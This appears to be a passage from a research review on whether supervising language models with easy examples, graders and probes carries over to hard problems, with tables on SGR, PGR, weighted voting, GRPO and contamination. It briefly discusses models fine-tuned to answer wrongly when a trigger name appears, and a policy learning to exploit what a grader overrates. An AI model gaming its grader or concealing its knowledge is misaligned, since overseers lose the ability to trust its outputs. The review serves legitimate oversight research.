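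The comparison is limited because long solutions are much harder to learn than the short answers in ARC, and because the reasoning study measured transfer between subjects rather than between levels of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues also report that the training loss converged in every bin and that final training accuracy averaged 84%. The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an instruction-tuned model answers many of the easy questions correctly before any training.

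Their own results on larger datasets are the best evidence against undertraining as a general explanation. Training on an MMLU-Pro bin took about 750 steps, ten times as many as on ARC, but transfer still weakened with distance.

On ARC, by contrast, scores hardly changed even in neighbouring bins, so there was no benefit to carry over to distant ones. The models may have trained too little, or they may have had little left to learn from school science questions. Kordi and colleagues excluded two other datasets, IFEval and GPQA-Extended, from their main results because bins of fewer than 55 examples gave no meaningful sign of learning. By the same reasoning, ARC should not count as evidence against easy-to-hard transfer. A simple check would be to cut the MMLU-Pro bins to 117 questions and repeat the training. If the pattern disappeared there too, bin size would be a likely explanation for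 the ARC result.

### Two earlier studies

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, also used leaderboard results and IRT, but found that the resulting ratings agreed fairly well with human judgement. They showed people pairs of questions and asked which was harder. Guessing would agree with IRT on 50% of pairs, while the majority agreed with it on 94% of pairs from GSM8K, 74% from ARC and 73% from Winogrande, a test of common sense.

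The 74% agreement for ARC is modest, corresponding to a rank correlation of about 0.47 (Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree). Many participants also said it was hard to rank the ARC and Winogrande questions. Kordi and colleagues add that the earlier team had selected leaderboard models whose rankings best matched human judgements, which would raise the agreement. Comparing two questions directly is probably also a better measure of human difficulty than school grade or answer length. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. People and models agree well about which arithmetic problems are hard, where more steps make a problem harder for both, and less well about science questions.

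Ding and colleagues also trained models on seven levels of difficulty and compared each with a third kind of baseline, a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. As in the later study, the benefit was greatest when training and test difficulty were similar. For two of the three datasets, competition mathematics and chess puzzles, the difficulty ratings came from human performance, so this pattern can appear without model-based ratings. However, the mathematics experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are not public, and the chess experiments used small GPT-2 models trained on chess games. By default, each comparison also used only one model trained on randomly chosen questions, so the baseline is noisy.

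Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, asked a different question. They are a different group from the one behind *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. They wrote pairs of questions in which the harder one requires everything the easier one does and something more. In one pair, the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. Their consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the hard one:

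consistency = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

The sums run over all pairs, and each P is the model's chance of solving that question in one attempt. Suppose the model has a 0.9 chance on the easy question and 0.8 on the hard one in the first of two pairs, and 0.5 and 0.2 in the second. Its consistency is (0.72 + 0.10)/1.0 = 0.82, compared with an average of 0.70 on the easy questions alone.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the share of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with that share, though a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did better than hard problems alone. Kordi and colleagues cite this as evidence that training on hard data carries over to easy questions. The result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because consistency measures success on easy questions, and a model could become more consistent without solving any more of the hard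 ones.

### Does transfer change with model size?

Neither of the main studies found that larger models transfer better from easy to hard examples. On MMLU, Hase and colleagues measured a supervision gap recovered (SGR) near 100% for Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. Kordi and colleagues tested models from 1B to 14B parameters and found that transfer was similarly weak across sizes, although the larger models were more accurate overall.

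Neither result rules out a trend with model size. The interval for the 70B model on MMLU extends 0.59 on either side of the estimate. If the intervals for the smaller models are about as wide, the experiment might miss even a doubling of SGR with size. In the ten-bin experiments, the same bin is harder for some models than for others. By the IRT formula, a model of ability −1 has a 5% chance of answering a question of difficulty 2, while a model of ability 2 has a 50% chance. A large model may have no room to improve in the easiest bins, and a small one may be guessing in the hardest, so similar-looking results at 1B and 14B could have different causes. A better comparison of sizes would use questions that each model solves about equally often before training.

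*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that model size clearly affected transfer between subjects. With the same data and training, Qwen3 14B improved broadly, the 8B and 4B models improved less, and the 1.7B model gained little or got worse, even on mathematics. The smallest model also kept writing very long answers, which suggests that it had copied the form of the solutions more than the reasoning. If the same holds for transfer from easy to hard problems, experiments on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters would underestimate how well larger ones generalize, at least for long written solutions.

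The consistency scores of untrained models allow another comparison across sizes. The table shows the results for mathematics, in per cent. The last column is the failure rate on easy questions whose hard version the model solved, divided by the failure rate on all easy questions.

| Model | Hard questions | Easy questions | Consistency | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.7 | 34.3 | 57.9 | 0.64 |
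| Llama 2 13B | 8.1 | 48.6 | 67.2 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.2 | 70.5 | 83.7 | 0.55 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 34.7 | 68.6 | 83.6 | 0.52 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 58.2 | 82.6 | 90.7 | 0.53 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 75.7 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 77.8 | 87.4 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.8 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 0.61 |

Consistency rises with size in all three families, but so does accuracy on the easy questions. At every size, solving the harder version of a question reduces a model's chance of failing the easier one by only about a third to a half, with no clear trend as size increases. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes do not follow difficulty much more closely than those of smaller models.

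### What both sets of results support

Both studies are consistent with the view that easy examples help a model use abilities it already has. Neither shows a model learning from easy examples to do something it couldn't do before. Easy data should therefore be most useful for a base model with broad knowledge and little practice at the task, and least useful for a model already trained extensively to answer questions.

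They also agree that the size of the gap matters. When Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on college science, SGR was 97% with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Part of the first drop may come from switching from MMLU to ARC. The second drop is within ARC, but it could be chance because there were so few college questions. Still, the direction is the same as in the ten-bin experiments, and third-grade questions remained useful for a college-level test.

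When correct labels are available at every difficulty level, training on a mixture of levels seems safest. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, training on all the data gave the best score across all test questions, though not on the hard ones alone. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models on a teacher's corrections of the models' own attempts. Sets of very easy or very hard problems generally gave worse results than a varied set, although the sets also came from different sources. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) chose training examples by measuring transfer between difficulty levels. On Sudoku and synthetic word problems, this method beat the strongest alternative for all three models tested, by about 2 points for Qwen2.5 3B and 5 to 6 points for the 7B version.

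People supervising a model that surpasses them could not build such a mixture and would have to choose how difficult their training examples should be. Harder examples are closer to the problems that matter, but they cost more to label and contain more errors. Hase and colleagues simulated this choice on MMLU by making labels wrong twice as often in the hard data as in the easy data. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, a classifier trained on the easy data did better on hard questions than one trained on the hard data. The questions covered high-school and college science. With a wider gap in difficulty, easy data would start at a greater disadvantage, so the hard labels would need more errors before easy data became the better choice.

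## Do graders and reinforcement learning carry over from easy to hard problems?

A grader trained only on easy problems can help a model with harder ones, most clearly by choosing among many attempts at the same problem. The evidence for reinforcement learning with such a grader is weaker, because most of the improvement was on easy test problems. When answers to hard problems are available, reinforcement learning often works best when the training problems are hard for the model but it sometimes solves them. Easy supervision can still be useful when nobody has those answers.

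### Checking a solution and finding one

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 19 × 23 = 437, but finding the factors of 437 takes some searching. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* applies this idea to training, hypothesizing that a grader (a reward model) trained on easy problems carries over to hard ones better than a model trained to write solutions. A hard problem may need a longer solution or an unusual idea, but many of the steps resemble steps in easier solutions, and a grader can check them one at a time. If the hypothesis holds, people could label solutions to problems they understand, train a grader on those labels, and use it to assess attempts at problems too hard for them.

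The experiments used MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five levels. Levels 1 to 3 counted as easy, and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The models could learn from solutions and answers to the easy problems but had only the questions for the hard ones. The test set has 500 problems from all five levels, and the reported percentages imply that 238 are easy and 262 hard. The models were the 7B and 34B versions of Llemma, a mathematics family built on Code Llama, which is based on Llama 2.

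The training solutions came from PRM800K and MetaMath. A base version of GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions, and people marked each step as right or wrong. ChatGPT wrote the MetaMath solutions, and a companion dataset, Math-Shepherd, supplies automatic step labels for them. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained to write solutions, on all 500 test problems with one attempt at each.

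| Solutions | Model | Trained on all levels | Trained on easy levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 7B | 20.6 | 19.8 | 0.8 |
| PRM800K | 34B | 25.6 | 24.8 | 0.8 |
| MetaMath | 7B | 31.4 | 30.0 | 1.4 |
| MetaMath | 34B | 35.4 | 32.2 | 3.2 |

The largest gap is 3.2 points, or 16 questions, for the 34B model. It is the only sign that the larger model loses more from easy training, and it disappears with the PRM800K solutions.

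These scores mix easy and hard test questions. Separate results for hard questions exist only for the 7B model. On those questions, the version trained on easy levels did slightly better than the one trained on all levels, and it answered only one or two fewer correctly than the one trained on hard levels alone. The paper describes transfer as difficult in both directions, but in these results, training on easy levels instead of hard ones barely lowered the 7B model's score on hard questions. That score was low, between 10% and 15%, whichever levels the model trained on.

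### Two kinds of reward model

An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is correct. These labels are easy to produce when the correct answer is available, but they also mark a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. A process reward model learns from a label on every step, and it gives each step of a new solution a probability of being correct. People can label the steps, or a program can do so by completing the solution several times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

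The researchers also trained a combined model on both kinds of label, then tested all three 7B graders on balanced sets of right and wrong items, where guessing scores 50%.

| Grader | Judging single steps | Judging whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process reward model | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

Each grader did best on the task it was trained for, and the combined model did about as well as the better grader on each test. The combined model was also the most useful for choosing between solutions from models trained on PRM800K. On MetaMath, adding outcome labels gave no clear benefit, possibly because its automatic step labels already derive from final answers.

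### Weighted voting

In majority voting, a model attempts a question many times and the most common final answer wins. Weighted voting counts each attempt by its grade instead:

weight of an answer = sum, over all attempts that reach it, of (step score 1 × step score 2 × … × last step score)

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a question whose correct answer is 10.

| Attempt | Final answer | Step scores | Product |
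|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.40 |

The majority chooses 36, by three votes to two, while weighted voting chooses 10, by 1.21 to 0.40. In a similar case, a level 5 question involved a robot that needs 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway. The wrong answer, 36 metres, received 139 votes, and the right one, 10 metres, received 99. A typical attempt that reached 36 mixed up hours and seconds, and the grader gave it a very low score. Weighted voting chose the right answer, by 23.7 to 11.3.

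A simpler method, best-of-n, keeps only the attempt with the highest grade. It did worse than weighted voting in these experiments. A single overrated solution can make best-of-n pick a wrong answer. If a sixth attempt in the example above gave a different wrong answer, such as 25, and scored 0.85, best-of-n would pick it. Weighted voting would not, because the correct answer has a total of 1.21.

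With PRM800K solutions, the easy-trained 34B model scored 24.8% with one attempt per question and 46.0% by majority vote over 256 attempts. The paper's headline score for a 34B model with a grader is 52.5%, using 1,024 attempts. Some of the increase from 46.0% to 52.5% may come from the extra attempts, but weighted voting also beat majority voting when both used the same number of attempts, and by more on the hard levels.

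The researchers conclude that graders carry over from easy to hard problems better than solution-writers do, but their results support only the weaker claim that graders trained on easy problems remain useful on hard ones. Comparing the two kinds of transfer would require a grader trained on all levels, as they had for solution-writers, and the voting results include only graders trained on easy problems. The graders' larger advantage over majority voting on hard levels isn't decisive either, because majority voting fails more often there and a grader has more errors to correct.

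The 34B grader greatly improved the 7B model's results, and the 7B grader still improved the 34B model's. A smaller model can therefore help a larger one on problems harder than any the smaller model trained on, if the smaller model only chooses between solutions.

The researchers repeated the best-of-n test on programming problems with Code Llama at the same two sizes. They trained the models and the outcome graders on introductory problems, then tested them on 400 harder ones. The table gives the number solved, converted from the reported percentages.

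| Model | One attempt, trained on all levels | One attempt, trained on easy level | Grader's choice among 16 | At least one correct among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 9 | 9 | 18 | 34 |
| 34B | 17 | 19 | 35 | 63 |

The grader roughly doubled the number of hard problems solved at both sizes. If the last two columns refer to the same attempts, it chose a correct program for 53% of the problems that had one among the attempts at 7B, and 56% at 34B. The larger grader was not noticeably better at finding correct programs, so the larger pair solved more problems mainly because its model wrote more of them.

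### Training against an easy-trained grader

A grader can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, so that the model improves and no longer needs hundreds of attempts. The researchers trained the 7B model this way, mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes high-scoring attempts more likely. They also tried several rounds of DPO. The grader in the table is a process reward model trained on easy problems. In runs that used it, the model also received rewards for correct final answers to easy questions. All scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly with one attempt each.

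| Starting solutions | Reinforcement learning | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | None | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| PRM800K | PPO, easy questions, true answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| PRM800K | PPO, hard questions, true answers | 34.0 | 9.2 | 21.0 |
| PRM800K | PPO, all questions, grader | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath | None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| MetaMath | PPO, easy questions, true answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
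| MetaMath | PPO, all questions, grader | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath | DPO, easy questions, grader | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath | DPO, all questions, grader | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

The best overall score, 34.0%, is one point above the previous best for a comparable model trained with answers at every level, but it is weak evidence of easy-to-hard transfer. With PPO, the model answered 26 more questions correctly than before reinforcement learning, and only three of them were hard. With the PRM800K solutions, seven of the 48 additional correct answers were to hard questions. The hard scores have a sampling error of about 2 points, so neither gain on hard questions is reliable.

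The grader itself contributed even less. Adding the hard questions and the grader to PPO on easy questions with true answers yielded two more correct answers on the 262 hard test questions in both settings. With DPO, adding the hard questions lowered the hard score from 16.0% to 10.7%. The researchers also chose when to stop training based on accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels, which let true answers to hard problems influence the result.

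One possible reason for the contrast with weighted voting is that a model in training can learn to produce whatever the grader overrates, while a mistaken grade in a vote affects one attempt among many.

### Probes as graders

A grader can also be a linear probe on a model's internal activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes trained on easy questions can detect the right answer to a hard one even when the model answers wrongly. They fine-tuned six Pythia models (410M to 12B), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when a question contained the name Alice, and when it contained Bob they learned to make a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

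The researchers trained probes only on questions that mentioned Alice, then tested them on questions that mentioned Bob. They counted the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. In the addition dataset, for example, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number.

Their PGR has the same form as Burns and colleagues' but different endpoints. The lower endpoint is the AUC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's false answers, and the upper one is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. Averaged over the models, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap when it was trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, with every difficulty included in both sets. When it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested only on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 between endpoints of 0.53 and 0.87. The difference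 roughly measures the effect of the change in difficulty. In the simplest test, where the questions still mentioned Alice and only the difficulty changed, the probes lost a little accuracy.

Recovery from easy truthful questions to hard untruthful ones was higher in more capable models. The method that averaged 75% recovered 87% on Mistral 7B. Labels also mattered more than coverage of the data. Two methods that find a direction in the activations without labels did worse when they searched all the data than when they used only Alice's easy questions, and recovery for one of them fell from 54% on the easy questions to 15% on all the data.

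The experiment is in one way easier than the problem it represents, because fine-tuning had taught each model correct answers to Alice's questions, apparently at every level of difficulty. Only the probe was limited to easy questions. Mallen and colleagues show that such a probe can find knowledge that researchers have recently put into a model. Models might represent knowledge differently when they acquire it on their own and it concerns questions nobody can answer.

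### When a problem gives no signal

Many developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, such as a number that a program can compare with the known result. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at one problem and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. GRPO then compares every attempt with the group's average:

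advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards, but this doesn't help when the rewards are all equal.

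If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

When reinforcement learning scores pass-or-fail attempts against the average for the same problem, it gets a training signal only if some attempts succeed and others fail. For eight independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of this is 99% for p = 0.5, 57% for p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% for p = 0.01 or 0.99. A problem is therefore most useful when the model sometimes solves it, and its usefulness changes as the model improves.

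### Training on the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which problems a developer should train on if they can afford answers for only a tenth of them. They gave each model five attempts at every training problem in GSM8K and ranked the problems by how often the model solved them. They then used GRPO to train copies of the model for 1,000 steps each on the easiest tenth, a medium-difficulty tenth, the hardest tenth or a random tenth. The table shows the gain on GSM8K's test problems in percentage points. Phi-4 is a 14B model from Microsoft.

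| Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

The explanation fits how GRPO computes its updates. For Qwen3 4B, only 4% of the training steps on the easiest problems had mixed results, compared with 34% on the hardest. Llama 3.1 8B started from a lower score, so 21% of the steps on its easiest problems had mixed results, and the choice of problems mattered much less. Across all models and subsets, including those from a second task on tracking shuffled objects, the share of steps with mixed results accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the gains.

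The results are strong evidence against training on only the easiest problems, at least for the Qwen models and Phi-4. They are weaker evidence for choosing the hardest problems over a random selection, because training on a random selection scored within 5 points of training on the hardest for every model, and within about 1 point for Phi-4 and Llama. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on the hardest problems improved on a much harder competition, AIME 2025. That test had 15 questions, so the improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% is one more correct answer.

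Qwen3 14B's gain of 39 points means it started below 61% on grade-school arithmetic, which is surprisingly low for such a recent model. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Some Qwen models have even improved when trained with random rewards, so a large gain doesn't by itself prove that the model learned new mathematics.

An experiment on charts supports the same conclusion but has a confound. In *Chart-RL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, to answer questions about charts. Reinforcement learning on 448 multi-step questions raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 41.1% on one benchmark and from 36.4% to 40.6% on another. Training on just ten multi-step questions worked better than training on over 6,000 questions that ask for a single value. But the hard and easy questions came from different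 datasets, so the charts and question style changed along with the difficulty.

The results for Llemma 7B go in the opposite direction. With true answers, it scored 21.0% overall after PPO on hard questions, well below the 27.4% it scored after PPO on easy ones. The two findings are compatible if the benefit of training on hard problems depends on how often the model solves them. Llemma got about 12% of hard questions right, and on many level 5 problems it produced no correct solution even in a large number of attempts. The models that Pikus and colleagues trained could sometimes solve the hardest GSM8K problems. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so even a problem with no recorded success could soon produce a mix of right and wrong answers.

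### Problems the model never solves

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition of "hard" in *POPE*. They selected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never solved in up to 128 attempts, and tested whether adding easier problems to the training would eventually let the model solve the hard ones. The model already solved the easier problems about 30% or 60% of the time.

Adding easy problems to the training data sped up progress on the hard problems at first, but the model then levelled off below what it achieved by training on the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, which hinders progress on problems where it earns none. In a small demonstration with one easy and one hard problem, choosing an easy problem that closely resembled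 the hard one reduced the interference, but the model still took many more steps to solve the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone.

The remedy is to put the opening of a correct solution in the prompt and tell the model to build on it. Some attempts then succeed, so GRPO can compare them with the failed ones, and the improvement carries over to the same problems without the hint. On competition benchmarks, the model's accuracy rose from 48% to as much as 58%.

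*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) made hard problems easier in another way. It took problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts and rewrote each one as a question with four options, a question with ten options, and a question that reveals part of the answer (for 101, a hint such as "1_ _"). The model still had to write out the full answer. Each problem started in its easiest form and moved to the next harder form once the model solved it at least half the time. On problems the models had originally failed, accuracy rose by 10.1 points for Qwen3 4B and 8.6 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The models also improved on other benchmarks, which makes it unlikely that they had only memorised answers.

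These experiments suggest that training on ordinary easy problems does little to help a model solve problems it never solves, while training on easier versions of those hard problems can work. Both remedies require the correct answer to the hard problem, and the hints also require part of a solution. Human supervisors would have neither for problems beyond their ability. All of these results come from models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and a larger model might sometimes solve the same problems without help.

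### Two claims about difficulty

Pikus and colleagues' results support the claim that a model learns more from hard problems with known answers than from the same number of easy ones. They do not test whether labels on easy problems alone are enough for good performance on hard ones, which could also be true.

These experiments answer different practical questions. A developer who can buy answers at any level of difficulty should ask which training problems improve the model most. For Qwen3 14B, training on the hardest tenth of GSM8K gained 39 points, compared with 8 for the easiest tenth. A supervisor who can't answer the hardest problems needs to know how easy labels compare with no labels, and with the ceiling set by hard labels. The GSM8K experiment measures neither comparison on hard test problems, apart from the 15 competition questions.

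Pikus and colleagues rank GSM8K problems by how often a model fails, but even the hardest are grade-school arithmetic that an adult can easily check. People could follow the advice to train on hard examples by choosing, from the problems they can check, the ones the model gets wrong most often.

The disadvantage of easy problems also comes partly from the algorithm. GRPO needs a mixture of successes and failures, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. Supervised training and examples in a prompt don't have this requirement, and easy examples did help with hard questions in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

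The results of Qu and colleagues more directly challenge the claim that easy supervision suffices, because they did test whether training on easier problems helps with hard ones. Their results limit the claim to problems that a model can already solve at least occasionally. Graders have the same limitation, since weighted voting can't choose a correct solution that the model never wrote.

Larger models solve more hard problems at least occasionally, so a grader has more correct solutions to find. But they also solve more of the problems that people can check every single time, and GRPO gets no signal from those. To see which effect is stronger, researchers could train several sizes of Qwen3 separately on easy and hard levels of MATH, choosing problems so that each model initially solves both sets equally often, and then test every model on new hard problems. Similar results from both kinds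 of training at every size would be good evidence that easy supervision suffices for problems of this kind.

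## Could the results be peculiar to one model family?

Some of the results probably are peculiar to one family. Random rewards raised the mathematics scores of some Qwen2.5 models almost as much as correct rewards did, while Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing. A study of weak supervision that used only Qwen2.5 could therefore report gains that had little to do with the supervisor. Families also differ in how closely their small models are related to their large ones, and in how many test questions the models saw during pretraining.

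### Differences between sizes besides size

Pythia comes closest to a set of models that differ only in size, because every model was trained on the same text in the same order. But 300 billion tokens is about 4,300 per parameter for the 70M model and only 25 for the 12B model, so the small models are much closer to the limit of what they can learn.

According to the Llama 3.2 model card, Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning larger networks, then trained them to match the next-token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 describes similar training for the dense models up to 14B, with the 32B and 235B models as teachers, but only after pretraining. Researchers can therefore avoid this direct influence by using Qwen3's base models, although earlier Qwen models generated some of the text those were trained on. Using base models doesn't help with Llama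 3.2, because Meta used the larger models' probabilities during pretraining.

Shared ancestry could make a supervisor's mistakes resemble its student's, which would lower PGR. Suppose the supervisor gets 30% of the items wrong and the strong ceiling 10%. Suppose also that the student keeps all the correct labels and corrects half of the wrong ones for which it knows the answer. Then

PGR = ½ × (supervisor's error rate − rate of shared errors) / (supervisor's error rate − ceiling's error rate)

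If the supervisor's and the ceiling model's mistakes are unrelated, they share errors on 3% of the items, and PGR is ½ × 27/20, or 0.68. If the supervisor also gets wrong every item the ceiling model gets wrong, they share errors on 10%, and PGR is 0.50.

Learning from a larger model also makes the supervisor more accurate. If its error rate fell to 20% and it still shared all of the ceiling's errors, PGR would stay at 0.50, but the gap would be half as wide and the standard error about twice as large. The experiment would also be less realistic, because some of the supervisor's knowledge would come from the student or a closely related model, whereas human supervisors will not have learned their judgement from the system they supervise.

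In *CritICL*, Wu and colleagues ranked types of mistake by frequency and compared the combined ranking from three small models with that of a large model. The rank correlation was 0.91 within Qwen2.5 and 0.88 within Llama, but only 0.46 and 0.43 across the two families. If each correlation covers the 20 most common types, the 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 0.96 for 0.91 and 0.0 to 0.75 for 0.46, so the difference is probably real. The researchers suggest that shared architecture and training explain the higher correlations within families, but they did not test this.

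Direct training on a larger model's outputs doesn't seem to be the main reason that small and large models in a family make similar types of mistakes. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B had correlations of 0.74 and 0.78 with Llama 3.1 70B, one of their teachers, but Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B had slightly higher correlations with Qwen2.5 72B. These correlations describe types of mistakes, whereas PGR depends on whether two models fail on the same questions. EleutherAI got its positive results with a Qwen supervisor and a Llama student, so the basic weak-to-strong effect does not require a shared family.

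### How to detect contamination

A model that has seen a test question may be able to finish it from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models wrote the rest word for word. MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 are older mathematics tests than AIME 2025 and the version of LiveMathBench used in the study. The table shows the percentage of questions completed exactly.

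| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. Qwen's sharp drop on this newer test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 saw many of the older questions in training. The researchers found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3.

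Some question endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama each completed 5% of the questions in LiveMathBench. Llama completed 17.8% of those in MATH-500, so it may have seen some of them too, or their endings may be more predictable.

A test can be contaminated even if the completion rate is low, because a model may have trained on near copies of the questions. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a blog post by a co-author of the random-reward study, suggests that Qwen trained on MATH questions with the numbers changed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and validation sets are so similar.

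### Which way contamination biases the results

If a model has memorised a share m of the test answers and can recall all of them, its score rises from a to m + (1 − m)a. When several scores rise this way with the same m, the differences between them are multiplied by 1 − m. The table applies this to an easy-to-hard experiment in which the model has memorised half of the hard test items.

| | Zero-shot | Trained on easy | Trained on hard | Gap between the trained models | SGR |
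|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 40% | 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Model recalls answers from the start | 70% | 75% | 80% | 5 | 0.50 |
| Model recalls answers only after training | 40% | 75% | 80% | 5 | 0.88 |

Contamination makes easy data look closer to hard data than it is in both cases. If the model can already recall the answers zero-shot, SGR is unaffected, although a narrower gap makes it noisier. If the model first needs training to recall them, for example because it doesn't yet know the answer format, SGR is too high. Easy examples can teach the format just as well as hard ones, so answers the model had memorised are counted as gains from training on easy data.

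Contamination can bias PGR in either direction. Suppose the supervisor scores 50%, the student 60% and the ceiling 70%, so PGR is 0.50. Now suppose the large model has memorised half the answers and the supervisor has not. If the large model still recalls them after training on weak labels, the student scores 80%, the ceiling 85%, and PGR rises to 0.86. If training on weak labels suppresses the memorised answers but training on true labels does not, the student stays at 60% and PGR falls to 0.29. If both the supervisor and the large model have memorised the same half and recall it, all three scores rise and PGR stays at 0.50. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, so contamination could make PGR rise with model size even if generalization does not improve.

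The effect of contamination also depends on how researchers rate difficulty. If they use school grade, a memorised hard question stays in the hard set and makes that set look easier for the model. If they use how often models fail, a question that many models have memorised ends up in an easy bin, which leaves the hard bins with questions that models haven't memorised. Contamination would then exaggerate the difference between easy and hard questions. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination and expect comparisons between bins to limit its effect. Those comparisons would help most if memorised questions were spread evenly across the bins, which is unlikely with model-based ratings.

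### Training on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO on mathematics questions with six kinds of reward. The table gives the gain on MATH-500 for each, in percentage points and as a share of the gain from correct rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 1.00 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 0.93 |
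| Correct answer, with a single training question | 26.0 | 0.89 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 0.83 |
| Chance alone, with a probability of one half | 21.4 | 0.74 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 | 0.47 |

Most of these experiments were repeated on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most rewards, including rewards for wrong answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models almost never improved with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained clearly more from rewards for correct answers than from the other rewards, which changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

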